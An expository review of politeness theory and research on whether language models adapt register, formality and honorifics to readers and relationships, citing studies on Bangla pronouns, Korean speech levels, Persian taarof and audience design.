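In Brown and Levinson's formula, W rises steadily with distance. The sociolinguist Nessa Wolfson disagreed. She argued that people treat strangers and intimates rather similarly, and put most effort into politeness with those in between, such as acquaintances, colleagues and casual friends. She called this pattern the bulge, and reasoned that strangers and intimates know where they stand with each other, while people in the middle still have a relationship to negotiate. On this view, Marta would need to be more careful with Ms Lindqvist after a few friendly meetings than in their first exchange.

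Boxer (1993), in *Social distance and speech behaviour*, rejects Wolfson's bulge theory on the basis of indirect complaints, in which people grumble to each other about something neither of them caused. These complaints often build rapport, and Boxer found them almost as common among strangers as among friends. This is evidence against a bulge, but it doesn't support a steady effect of distance either. It also covers only one kind of talk, so compliments or invitations could still follow Wolfson's pattern.

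Wolfson may also be describing something different from Brown and Levinson. Someone can compliment acquaintances more often than strangers, as Wolfson expected, and still word a request to a stranger more carefully. *Politeness theory and relational work* (Locher and Watts, 2005) argues that research based on Brown and Levinson is about softening face-threatening acts, which is not the same as politeness. In Locher and Watts's view, the people involved work out what counts as polite, and researchers should not try to predict it. If they are right, the formula might help estimate how much Marta will soften her news, but it could not determine whether Daniel will find the result considerate.

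### Honorifics and social position

A more basic objection comes from Japanese, where speakers have to mark their relationship to the listener even when there is nothing to soften. Pizziconi (2003), in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, sets out the arguments of two critics, Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide. Matsumoto's example is the sentence "today is Saturday", which can end with *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, in increasing order of formality. The ending doesn't change the meaning, and the sentence threatens nobody's face, but the speaker still has to choose an ending to suit the listener. If such forms existed to soften threats to face, every Japanese sentence would have to contain a threat.

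Matsumoto concluded that honorifics, the forms that mark respect or formality, show people's relative positions. She also argued that the desire to be free from imposition is alien to Japanese culture, where people see themselves mainly as members of groups. One of her examples is the greeting *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, literally a request that the listener treat the speaker favourably. It imposes on the listener, but Japanese speakers consider it polite. Haugh (2005) reports that most researchers who have studied this question in languages other than English also find the emphasis on freedom of action biased towards Anglo-American ideas of politeness.

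Ide distinguishes between volition, in which speakers choose a strategy to suit their aims, and discernment (*wakimae* in Japanese), in which they follow the form that their role and the situation require. She argues that discernment is more prominent in Japanese and volition in American English. Her later paper, *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness*, partly traces *wakimae* to a Japanese sense of self that separates an in-group from an out-group.

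Pizziconi agrees that speakers use honorifics even when there is no threat to face, and that Brown and Levinson put too much weight on calculation and too little on fixed norms. But she argues that Japanese speakers do care about personal territory. They also soften statements about other people, for example by asking the equivalent of "aren't you getting a bit overexcited?" instead of saying "you're overexcited". She expects cultures to differ in what counts as a loss of face and how openly people attend to it, but to protect face in much the same ways.

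She also points to a 1982 paper by Ide, which described speakers using honorifics to create temporary distance or intimacy, or to protect themselves. Strict rules alone could not explain these uses, because the speaker chooses a form for its effect. In a 1986 paper, Ide and her colleagues treated discernment as setting the minimum a speaker owes, and volition as the range of changes the speaker may make to it.

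Both accounts can be right. Social norms and the pair's own habits set the usual level of formality, and people can depart from it for effect, as Marta would if she sent Tom a formal letter. Brown and Levinson's theory explains these departures better than it explains the usual level. Anyone who writes for somebody else, whether a secretary or an AI assistant, therefore needs to know how formal the two people usually are with each other. A writer working in English can sometimes use neutral wording, but one working in Japanese has to choose a level of politeness even to say what day it is.

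## Do language models write in one default register?

When Marta asks an assistant to write to Daniel and doesn't say how the two of them usually talk, the email comes out in the model's default register. Researchers who have counted the grammatical features of model text have found that models tend to differ from human writing in the same directions, but how far they differ, and how formal they are to begin with, varies with the kind of text. This variation makes the default harder to describe, and perhaps to correct, than a single register would be.

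### Measuring register by bundles of features

Biber and Conrad's point that registers differ in how often features occur is based on multidimensional analysis, a method Biber published in 1988. A program counts 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in each text, such as past-tense verbs, contractions and nominalizations (nouns made from other words, like "completion" from "complete"). Factor analysis, a statistical technique, then groups the features that rise and fall together. In an example from *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025), past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in stories and rare in legal contracts, so they belong to one group, which Biber interpreted as a scale from narrative to non-narrative writing.

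Biber found six of these scales, or dimensions, in English. A text's score on each one is a weighted sum of its feature counts.

| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, like conversation ("you", present tense, "I think") | Informational (many nouns, long words) |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Dependent on the situation ("here", "later") | Explicit about what it refers to |
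| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral |
| 5 | Abstract | Not abstract |
| 6 | Put together on the spot, like speech | Tightly packed |

The counts are stable only in texts of about 400 tokens or more (a token is a word or part of one). The method therefore can't score Marta's ten-word note to Tom, and most of its findings about models come from articles, essays and stories rather than short messages.

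### Where models depart from human writing

Milička and colleagues applied the method to 16 models. They gave each model the first 500 words of texts from a corpus of recent British English to continue, and compared the continuations with what the human authors had written next. Because people's style also drifts within a text, they divided each model's average shift by the standard error of the difference between the two parts of the human texts.

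Most models moved towards the informational end of dimension 1 and the explicit end of dimension 3, but they reproduced the narrative dimension fairly well. The shift on dimension 3 was the most consistent and often very large. This dimension is also the closest to common ground, because a reader can interpret words like "here" or "later" only by knowing the writer's circumstances. Models used fewer such words and spelled out more, as Marta does for Ms Lindqvist but not for Tom. However, the corpus consists of published texts written for strangers, so we can't tell from this result how models write to a close colleague.

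In one example, the original author reflects on having used "hope so" as an apology in advance. The best-performing model, a version of Llama 3.1, continued in the same plain voice. GPT-4.5 wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" and used many adjectives.

The models did much worse in Czech, which makes up far less of their training data. Milička and colleagues used eight dimensions designed for Czech, so the scores are only roughly comparable with the English ones. Still, the best Czech result was about as far from human writing as the worst English ones. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, had no systematic effect in either language.

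Continuing someone's text is an easier test than most assistants face, because the first 500 words show the model which register to copy. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models only a description of the situation, such as the topic and who was speaking, and asked them to produce text in five registers: conversation, introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news.

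The researchers then compared whole collections of texts, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. They turned each text into a list of 67 numbers, one for each of Biber's features, and calculated a similarity for every pair of texts. The similarity is 1 if two texts have identical numbers and falls towards 0 as they differ. The squared discrepancy is:

**MMD² = (average similarity between human texts) + (average similarity between model texts) − 2 × (average similarity between a human text and a model text)**

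If people and the model write alike, the three averages are nearly equal and the result is close to zero.

The measure can also detect a difference that a comparison of averages would miss. Suppose half of Marta's emails are very formal and the other half very casual, and an assistant writes all of hers at a level exactly in between. The average formality is the same. But two of Marta's own emails are alike only half the time, giving an average similarity of about 0.5, while the assistant's emails are all alike, giving 1. If the similarity between one of hers and one of the assistant's is 0.1, the result is 0.5 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.3, which is a large discrepancy. (These numbers are made up.)

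In the study by Nieth and colleagues, two samples of human text usually differed by no more than about 0.0025. Every model was farther than that from human writing in every register, and the gap was especially large for conversation. The ranking of the models also changed with the register. Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus came closest in academic and how-to writing. Some smaller models came closer to human writing than much larger ones. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little. Rewording the prompt for conversation changed the distances but not the order of the models.

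In nearly every register, nearly all the models used more nominalizations, more clauses beginning with "-ing" verbs, longer words and more adjectives before nouns than people did, and they used the past tense less. All the models' conversations were less involved than real ones. In four of the five registers, the models' texts also tended to vary less than people's, as in the made-up example of Marta's emails, but in conversation they varied more.

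### Leaving the tone unspecified

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) studied models' values and, in the process, collected a large amount of text that models wrote without being given a genre. They asked five models which of two countries had, for example, "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy, and had them reason in writing before choosing. Four versions of the prompt set the reasoning in a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and a "neutral" version gave only the question.

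The neutral version produced formal, essay-like prose. Contractions were five to ten times as common in the Reddit and video versions. The neutral version also had the most hedges, such as "perhaps" and "seems", and its vocabulary was very close to the news article's. On subjective questions, stock phrases like "rich tapestry" were about twice as common in the neutral and news versions as in the Reddit and video versions.

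A request to compare two countries already sounds like an essay question, which may explain some of the formality, so the study can't establish that models are formal whenever the prompt doesn't specify a tone. It does show that leaving out the tone is not the same as asking for a neutral one, and that the same models write quite casually when the prompt names a casual genre.

Translation is a cleaner test because the model often has to choose between forms such as German *du* and *Sie*. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) had Gemma-3-27B translate English sentences from call centres, telephone conversations and casual chat, with no instruction about formality. They then calculated the percentage of translations that used formal wording, leaving out those with no recognisable marker of formality.

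| Language | Call centre | Telephone | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 78.0% | 9.9% | 10.6% |
| Spanish | 56.3% | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| French | 95.3% | 59.7% | 65.8% |
| Hindi | 95.0% | 51.8% | 68.2% |
| Italian | 29.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Japanese | 69.9% | 26.7% | 36.8% |
| Dutch | 29.4% | 4.3% | 0.0% |

Call-centre sentences came out formal most often in all seven languages. Presumably something in the sentences themselves, such as a mention of a booking, changed the model's choice. The languages also differed a great deal. In French, the model was formal in about two-thirds of casual chat, where friends would say *tu*. In another of the paper's tests, "I am glad that you agree", written to a friend in a messenger chat, was translated into French with *vous*.

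A formal default is a problem only where it doesn't suit the reader. Merx and colleagues compared each language's figure for casual chat with how well the model's translations of social media posts suited their audience, as rated by another AI model. The more formal the default, the worse the fit (a rank correlation of −0.96 across the seven languages). For news, the correlation was close to zero. All these figures come from one model, and other models may have quite different defaults.

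### A game of awkward emails

Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, studied messages much closer to Marta's. They built a game in which the player works in human resources at a fictional company and has to write five difficult emails. The player must:

- refuse a new employee, Sam, a private office without dampening his enthusiasm;
- reconcile two colleagues whose advertising project is failing;
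- persuade Dave, who was hired to work remotely and has a newborn son, to come back to the office;
- find out what is really bothering a quiet engineer who has been there for ten years;
- offer a job back to an investor's son, on condition that he understands why he lost it.

The researchers collected over 600 emails written by people, by models, or by people and then rewritten by models. GPT-4o played the employees who received the emails and judged whether each one had achieved its aim. Gemini 3 Flash rated each paragraph from 1 to 7 for empathy and for formality.

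Most of the model emails were both formal and empathetic. Human emails varied much more, and many were casual, whether warm or cold. One player answered Sam with "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem." Few emails from either group were formal and cold.

When models rewrote human emails, they moved them towards the formal, empathetic group, and the emails farthest from that group changed the most. One player had told Dave that the company was very rigid and made no exceptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's version opened by congratulating Dave on the birth of his son, which raised the empathy score by 5 points and the formality score by 1.8.

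The researchers also asked Qwen 3 30B to rewrite model emails so that they would score 1 out of 7 on both scales, and it failed. When they added curt human emails as examples, more of the rewrites were curt, but human curtness was still improbable under the model, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among at each token, so a higher value means less probable text. The curt human emails had a perplexity of 39 without examples and 10.8 with them, compared with about 2.4 for the model's own attempts at curt emails.

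People passed the scenarios 23.5% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash (22% each). Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 28%, Qwen 3 48% and Kimi K2 54%. Models tend to write longer emails, which an AI judge might favor, so the researchers ran another comparison with models held to human lengths. The gap shrank, but Kimi K2 still passed 30% and Qwen 3 14%, against 6% for people.

Emails that people drafted and models rewrote often did best. In Sam's scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 40% of the time when writing alone and almost always when rewriting a human draft. This advantage was less consistent when other models judged the emails, though the strongest model writers beat people under every judge tested.

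The judges disagreed about tact, which the researchers defined separately for each scenario as, roughly, getting the message across without saying too much. To soften the refusal, some emails mentioned that Sam's salary was rising from $150,000 to $200,000. Weaker judges, including GPT-4o, tended to favour an email that mentioned the raise. Stronger judges rated it lower, and Gemini 3 Flash called the mention of pay "slightly condescending and transactional". The researchers also consider mentioning the salary tactless, and their definition of tact reflects this view. Stronger judges preferred the more tactful emails in three of the five scenarios, but the pattern was much less clear in the other two. They also agreed with each other more than weaker judges did, reaching about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

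The pass rates don't measure how real employees would have reacted, because a model played every recipient. The differences in tone are better evidence, but the human emails are probably ruder than real office emails, since they come from people playing a game, some of whom were annoyed after failing repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues also checked the tone ratings against those of two people on only four emails. In Sam's scenario, models were told to write "a warm, professional email", so a model that wrote one was partly following instructions.

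More importantly for Marta, the writer is always a human resources officer, who could reasonably use a formal, empathetic tone to give an employee bad news. The game shows that models are much more uniform than people in this situation, but it doesn't test whether they would use the same tone with a friend.

### Where the default comes from

*The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) argues that the web pages and books that make up most of language models' training data lean towards formal, edited prose and include too little everyday speech and writing. The researchers tested this idea on words that express obligation. In stories written from the same prompts, people used words such as "must", "should" and "have to" 25.7 times per 10,000 words, compared with 7.6 times for GPT-4o and 9.7 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was mainly in "should", "have to" and "had to". In news-style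 narratives and answers to questions, models used "must" and "need to" at least as often as people. They also preferred "cannot" to "can't". The models' overall rates of obligation words were generally within the range of books published since 1920, while people's were often at or above the top of that range.

This fits the theory, but a more specific test did not clearly support it. If models had picked up the habits of published books, they should come closest to people on expressions that have become more common in books. Hart and colleagues compared changes in how often expressions appeared in books between 1960 and 2019 with the gaps between models and people. The correlations were weak, in the expected direction for negative expressions (0.26) and in the opposite direction for positive ones (−0.31). With only nine negative and seven positive expressions, neither figure is strong evidence.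 Hart and colleagues conclude that the influence of formal prose is not the full explanation.

A bigger problem for the theory is that base models, which have not been instruction-tuned, learn from much the same prose and can imitate people well. In the English test by Milička and colleagues, the Llama 3.1 model that came closest to human writing was a base model. Its shift was about as small as the shift between two halves of a human text, while the tuned version of the same model failed completely on some texts. An older base model, davinci-002, also did well, especially on the situation-dependent dimension that most models got wrong. Reinhart and colleagues (2025), cited by Nieth and colleagues, similarly found that Llama's base version was much closer to human writing than its tuned version. According to Hart and colleagues, the same study found that tuned models use more nominalizations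 and participial clauses.

This is the strongest evidence about causes, because it compares versions of the same model. However, Milička and colleagues gave the base models only the text to continue, but had to tell the tuned ones to continue it in the same style for at least five thousand words. Some of the difference may come from that instruction. They also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote quite differently when they gave it a copy of ChatGPT's standing instructions, so part of what users take for a model's natural voice may come from the company's instructions.

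Even if instruction tuning is responsible, we don't know which part of it. Nieth and colleagues point out that Apertus, tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to people than Llama 3.3 70B, tuned on more than 10 million, in every register except conversation. The two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers suggest only as a hypothesis that the number of examples matters.

Another possible cause is the preferences of the people who rate models' answers. Developers often show raters several answers and train the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If raters reward complete, courteous answers, a model could learn to be complete and courteous everywhere. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured raters' preferences. *Moral Mazes* offers only a loose parallel: GPT-4o, acting as a judge, mostly preferred emails written by models. Training on such judgments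 might reinforce the style, but the study did not test this.

### Is "generic" the right word?

Language models seem to have a set of default registers and to use whichever one the wording of the request suggests. Gemma's German, for example, sounds different in a call centre than in a chat between friends. Models used "need to" more than people did when answering questions, but far less than students did in essays. Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat version with the version that simply continues text, and found that fiction differed most between the two, while journalism and academic prose hardly differed.

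The models differ from human writers in similar ways. Their texts tend to have longer words, more nouns, fewer contractions, and less language that relies on the reader knowing the situation. They also usually vary less than people do within a register. "Generic" fairly describes that narrow range, but it wrongly suggests that models write the same way in every domain. Most of the models in these studies now have successors, so the size of the gaps may have changed, but Milička and colleagues found that newer and larger models were not necessarily closer to human writing.

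If Marta tells the assistant only that Daniel is her manager and the report is late, she will probably get a message in the usual register of an employee writing to a manager.

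## Do language models change their wording for a different person or relationship?

Besides saying that Daniel is her manager, Marta could tell the assistant that they normally joke with each other, or paste in his last few emails. This would help only if the model changed its wording in response. Models write casually when a prompt names a casual genre, but a relationship is a finer distinction than a genre. In the *Moral Mazes* game, the writer was always a human resources officer, so the game did not test whether wording changes with the writer's role.

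### Telling someone how they did

In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) compared how people and language models give feedback. In one scenario, Bob has just given a presentation and asks John how it went. The scenario states what John really thought, on a scale from zero to three hearts, and whether he wants to give accurate feedback, make Bob feel good, or both. Some scenarios leave out his goal. The study combined thirteen situations, four ratings and four versions of the goal to make 208 scenarios.

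The researchers first had models choose among eight set replies, such as "It was terrible" and "It wasn't bad", and compared their choices with those people had made in an earlier study. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human choices was 0.75, against 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.11 for the smallest Llama model. Like people, the best models often said that a poor performance "wasn't terrible" when the speaker wanted to be both kind and accurate. But people spread their choices over several replies, while a model usually gave the same one every time.

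Another version of the prompt gave John a race, a gender, a home city and an occupation, and the list of occupations included "a friend", "a colleague" and "an acquaintance". GPT-4o's correlation barely changed (0.76). The researchers added these details for variety and didn't compare a friend's replies with a critic's, so this result isn't evidence that models ignore friendship.

They then removed the set replies and collected 624 replies from 156 people and as many from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, which they told to be brief. When 156 evaluators compared the replies in pairs, the evaluators chose the model's over the human's in 66% of trials. This share was highest when John wanted to be accurate (72%) and lowest when the scenario gave no aim (58%).

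Yet the models' replies differed from people's. Zhao and Hawkins had two other models label the replies using Brown and Levinson's politeness theory, and checked the labels by hand. The better the performance, the more both people and models used positive politeness, such as compliments. People also used less negative politeness, such as hedges and indirect wording, presumably because good news needs less softening, but the models kept hedging. The models also tended to use words like "fabulous" and "excellent", where people wrote "awesome" and "great".

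Zhao and Hawkins guess that some evaluators paid little attention to John's opinion and aim and picked whichever reply sounded nicer, which would explain why evaluators preferred replies that miss the human pattern. They could not confirm this because the chosen and rejected replies were so alike. A program could tell human replies from model replies 83% of the time, but chosen replies from rejected ones only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

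The evaluators may also have had good reasons. When they compared a reply written for the stated aim with one written for a different aim, they preferred the matching reply in 75% of pairs written by models and 66% of pairs written by people, so the models fitted their wording to the aim more clearly. The feedback people typically write when a researcher asks for it isn't necessarily the best.

Bob might still judge differently from the evaluators, because he would know how John usually talks, while they were reading one-off remarks between invented people. Zhao and Hawkins warn that listeners may take hedged praise as fainter than the speaker meant, though they didn't test this. Their experiments support the claim that models adjust their wording to an aim. But because the experiments didn't vary how well Bob and John know each other, they give almost no information about whether models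 adjust to a relationship.

### Copying the other person's style

A model might also adapt without a description of the person, by picking up their style from the conversation. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested whether models shift their style toward the other speaker's, as people do. They took English conversations from film scripts, NPR radio interviews and a collection of everyday dialogues by language learners. A model read at least the first five turns and then replied as one of the speakers, which gave the researchers a model's reply and a person's reply to the same words. They tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, each before and after instruction tuning.

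For length, and for function words such as pronouns and articles, they scored how well a reply matched the turn before it:

**1 − |a − b| / (a + b)**

Here *a* and *b* are the two values. If Tom writes 10 words and the reply has 30, the length score is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. A 10-word reply scores 1, and a 90-word reply scores 0.2. The researchers also measured how many of the reply's words were new and how many proper names it shared with the previous turn.

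In all 48 comparisons, covering 16 models and three collections, the models shared more names with the previous turn than a random utterance from the same collection did. They also matched its length better in 81% of comparisons. The models often adapted to the previous turn significantly more than the human speaker had, in 62.5% of comparisons for length and 79% for reusing words.

Some of this may not be copying. The largest untuned Llama model used few quantifiers, such as "some", whether or not the other speaker had just used one. Only 27% of the human turns contained a quantifier, so leaving them out usually produced a match. The researchers also capped replies at 40 tokens, so the length scores are poor evidence of how long an assistant's reply to a short message would be without the cap.

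Instruction-tuned models generally copied the other speaker less than the untuned versions did, and this often brought them closer to people. Names were an exception, which tuned models repeated more than people did. Blevins and colleagues suggest that an untuned model has learned to continue a text in a consistent style, often that of a single author, and that tuning then encourages it to add something new. Tuned models also have default habits that can keep them from matching the other speaker's style. The largest tuned Gemma model, for example, used conjunctions such as "and" in 59% of its turns, while people used them in 39%.

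Models also come to use more similar grammar over a longer conversation. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave 17 copies of GPT-4o different ways of speaking and had each pair discuss what makes a day good. They then checked whether the grammatical structures one speaker used in the second half had appeared in the other speaker's first half and, for comparison, in the first half of an unrelated conversation. For a structure of average frequency, being in the same conversation raised the odds of a match by about 22%. In 650 recorded phone calls between people, the figure was about 26%.

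One pair of copies then held 506 conversations, during which their grammar grew steadily more alike. That trend alone could mean that both were returning to GPT-4o's default, although this would less easily explain the difference from unrelated conversations. Kandra and colleagues doubt that the process resembles human cooperation. GPT-4o bases each reply on the exact text of the whole conversation, which could produce the effect without any explicit model of the other speaker.

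Copying someone's style is different from tracking a relationship. Suppose Daniel writes to Marta, "Where's the report?" A model that matched his style when drafting her reply would write "Friday." But Daniel can be curt because he is the manager, and Marta can't because they have just quarrelled. The model can't learn either fact from his message. The style of a single message may also have nothing to do with the relationship, as when Tom writes stiffly because he has copied in a lawyer.

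When two people differ in status, matching the other person's wording can be the wrong response. An older Bangla speaker may call a younger one *tumi*, a familiar word for "you", and expect the respectful *apni* in return, so replying with *tumi* would be rude.

### Languages that force a choice

Bangla, also called Bengali, has three words for "you". *Apni* is for elders, strangers and people in authority, *tumi* is for peers and for speaking politely to someone younger, and *tui* is for close friends, siblings and children. For *BANGLASOCIALBENCH*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) wrote 590 scenarios that describe the people, the setting and the purpose, and asked 12 models to choose the pronoun. In another 392 scenarios, the models had to give the right title or kinship term. Across both sets, accuracy ranged from 46% for Llama 3 8B to 81% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Guessing would score about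 35%.

Most models were too polite far more often than they were too familiar. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B, for example, often chose the formal *apni* where native speakers wanted the more familiar *tumi* or *tui*. Mistakes were concentrated in informal settings and in cases where an older person addresses a younger one. Sijan and colleagues suggest that models have seen mostly formal Bangla in training.

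In 157 of the pronoun scenarios, native speakers accepted two different pronouns. The researchers could see how much probability six of the models gave each option. Five of the six typically put all of it on one pronoun, just as they did when only one was right. Their probabilities therefore gave no sign of the ambiguity, whereas a person who hesitated between *tumi* and *apni* might ask, or word the sentence to avoid both.

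Hindi and Bengali also mark respect for people who are only being talked about. In Hindi, "she is a doctor" can be *ve chikitsak hain* (respectful) or *vaha chikitsak hai* (plain). Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, examined 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language and found respectful forms in 86.6% of the Bengali ones and 77.9% of the Hindi ones. Hindi articles used respectful forms about twice as often as plain ones for women, but more than four times as often for men. Malala Yousafzai, for example, gets respectful forms in Bengali but not in Hindi. The researchers also had six models write and translate sentences about 1,000 subjects. The models' choices differed from Wikipedia's in ways that varied with the language, the task and the kind of person. Someone writing to Daniel in Hindi about Ms Lindqvist would have to choose how to refer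 to her as well as how to address him.

A writer has to choose the right form and then keep to it. Korean sentence endings mark the speaker's relationship to the listener. In *LoCar*, a test of Korean assistants for cars, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) told 11 models which of three speech levels to use and checked whether they did. A reply counted as wrong if even one sentence used another level.

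| | *Hapsyo* (formal, polite) | *Haeyo* (informal, polite) | *Hae* (casual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 81% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49% | 83% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 20% | 72% |
| Average of all 11 | 66% | 55% | 87% |

Models often confused the two polite levels. So did the AI judges, which agreed with human judges 69% of the time on their own and 94% once the researchers added a simple check of sentence endings. The casual level was the easiest on average, which suggests that excessive politeness comes mainly from the level models default to when none is specified. The comparison with the Bangla test is loose, because that test used another language and mostly other models.

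### Polite but wrong

In Persian, politeness can depend on the whole exchange as well as the wording. *Taarof* is a system of ritual courtesy in which people refuse offers they mean to accept and make offers they expect others to refuse. If an Iranian taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents 450 role-play scenarios, about 70% of which call for taarof.

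Rank and situation can change whether a person should accept an offer. An employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first, but a chief executive whose employee has brought in a traditional tea for everyone should accept, because refusing could seem disrespectful. GPT-4 graded the models' replies against the expected behaviour and agreed with human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people.

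| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as non-Iranians. They typically erred by accepting an offer at once, accepting a compliment instead of deflecting it, or making a request directly. A general politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what taarof required, so checking only for politeness would have missed most of the failures.

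The models seem to have learned more than these scores suggest. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. The English prompts already said that the scene was in Iran, and removing that detail made little difference to the larger models, so the language of the prompt was a much stronger cue than the stated setting. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may score higher, but a similar problem could arise whenever a user describes a relationship in a sentence or two and expects the model to act on it.

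### Working out a relationship from a conversation

Most of these scenarios state who the people are. If Marta pastes in an email thread instead, the model has to infer it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOTS-Bench*, tested this on 191 short videos of people talking. For each pair, a model rated how each person saw the relationship on six scales from −2 to +2:

- equal or unequal power;
- superficial or intense involvement;
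- pleasant or hostile feeling;
- personal or task-oriented purpose;
- temporary or lasting;
- cooperative or competitive.

Only an exact match counted, so random guessing would score 20%. On clips from an existing research collection, GPT-5 averaged 57%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 48%, and three open Qwen models between 24% and 35%. Power looked like the easiest scale, with 65% for GPT-5 and 51% for the smallest Qwen model, which scored 10–26% on the other five scales. Many of the clips probably have the same answer for power, so a model could score well on it without understanding much.

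Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models rely on words like "boss" or "father". They gave the largest Qwen model only the dialogue, then replaced all such words with neutral labels. Its average score fell from 31.4% to 29.0% on the research clips and from 37.8% to 33.6% on the YouTube clips. The words helped a little, but the model was not far above chance even with them.

There is no human accuracy score to compare these scores with. The annotators agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they started from ratings that GPT-5 had drafted and changed only 25.3% of them. The researchers acknowledge that using these drafts may have inflated GPT-5's score.

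Guan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are They to Each Other?*, compared models with people. They used 607 recorded conversations between people who either knew each other or had just met. A model had to classify the speakers as acquainted or not, and then identify the relationship if there was one. On a sample of 50 conversations, 27 native English speakers did the same task, some from transcripts and some from recordings.

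Accuracy alone is misleading because most pairs in the sample knew each other, so always answering "familiar" would score about 74%. The table therefore also includes macro F1, which averages the scores for each category so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

| | Familiar or stranger: accuracy | Familiar or stranger: macro F1 | Which relationship: accuracy | Which relationship: macro F1 |
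|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, transcript | 70.6% | 57.8% | 29.6% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, transcript | 76.0% | 68.8% | 48.7% | 28.9% |
| People, recording | 67.8% | 62.8% | 30.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT-audio-1.5, recording | 74.0% | 54.7% | 54.1% | 32.9% |

The models did at least as well as people on transcripts, while people were more balanced at telling strangers from acquaintances when they could hear the voices, but neither did well. On the full set, GPT-5 mini named the right relationship for 42.6% of the familiar pairs, whereas answering "friends" every time would have scored 62%. GPT-5.4 scored 41.4%, which fell to 25.5% at its highest reasoning setting. Having several copies of GPT-5 mini argue or compete over the answer raised its accuracy to 46.0% at best.

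The human raters also disagreed a lot about whether the speakers in a transcript knew each other or were strangers (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21). The conversations probably didn't contain enough evidence to tell, and friendly strangers can sound much like friends. But the raters didn't know the speakers, whereas Marta knows her relationship with Daniel, so matching the raters is a low standard for an assistant that writes in her name.

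Marta can tell the model about her history with Daniel, which avoids guesswork but makes the model depend on her account. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) compares models that see a series of social events directly with models that hear about them from a user. The models that relied on the user did consistently worse, in addition to any errors caused by the difficulty of the reasoning itself. If Marta says that Daniel made a fuss over nothing last week, the model will fit its wording to her description of him, whether or not it is accurate.

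## Do language models say less as a conversation builds common ground?

Within a conversation, a language model normally has an exact record of what it and the user have said, because the software passes along the earlier messages with each new one. People have much weaker memories, yet they use fewer words as they go on, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs found in a game where players described tangrams. In similar games, language models' descriptions mostly stay long.

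### Describing landmarks to locals and outsiders

In *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs* (2025), Ryskin, Gawel and colleagues gave three models a task like the one Isaacs and Clark had given New Yorkers. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 had to describe photographs of landmarks in New York and San Francisco. In half of the requests, the user claimed to live and work in the city, and in the other half, to live in an isolated region outside the US and never to have been abroad.

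GPT-4o averaged 75 words for locals and 88 for outsiders, while GPT-4 Turbo averaged 126 and 165. All three models also used proportionally more names, such as "Rockefeller plaza", with locals. When the user wanted to draw the scene from the description, GPT-4o's descriptions were almost the same length for both groups (159 words against 161), presumably because anyone drawing a building needs the same details.

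To see what happens when knowledge builds up during a conversation, rather than being stated by the user at the start, Ryskin and colleagues had a simulated user send GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo the same five pictures three times, in a new order each time, and ask about the arrangement. The user's messages got shorter from turn to turn, and so did the replies. Between the first and second turns, GPT-4o's reply shrank by about 40 words and GPT-4 Turbo's by about 68.

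The researchers then rewrote the user's messages so that they stayed roughly the same length. GPT-4 Turbo's reduction fell by half, to 34 words, and most of GPT-4o's disappeared. With 16 pictures and messages of constant length, GPT-4o's second reply was about 34 words longer than its first. Ryskin and colleagues conclude that the models may mainly have been matching the user's messages, much as the models tested by Blevins and colleagues matched the length of the previous turn.

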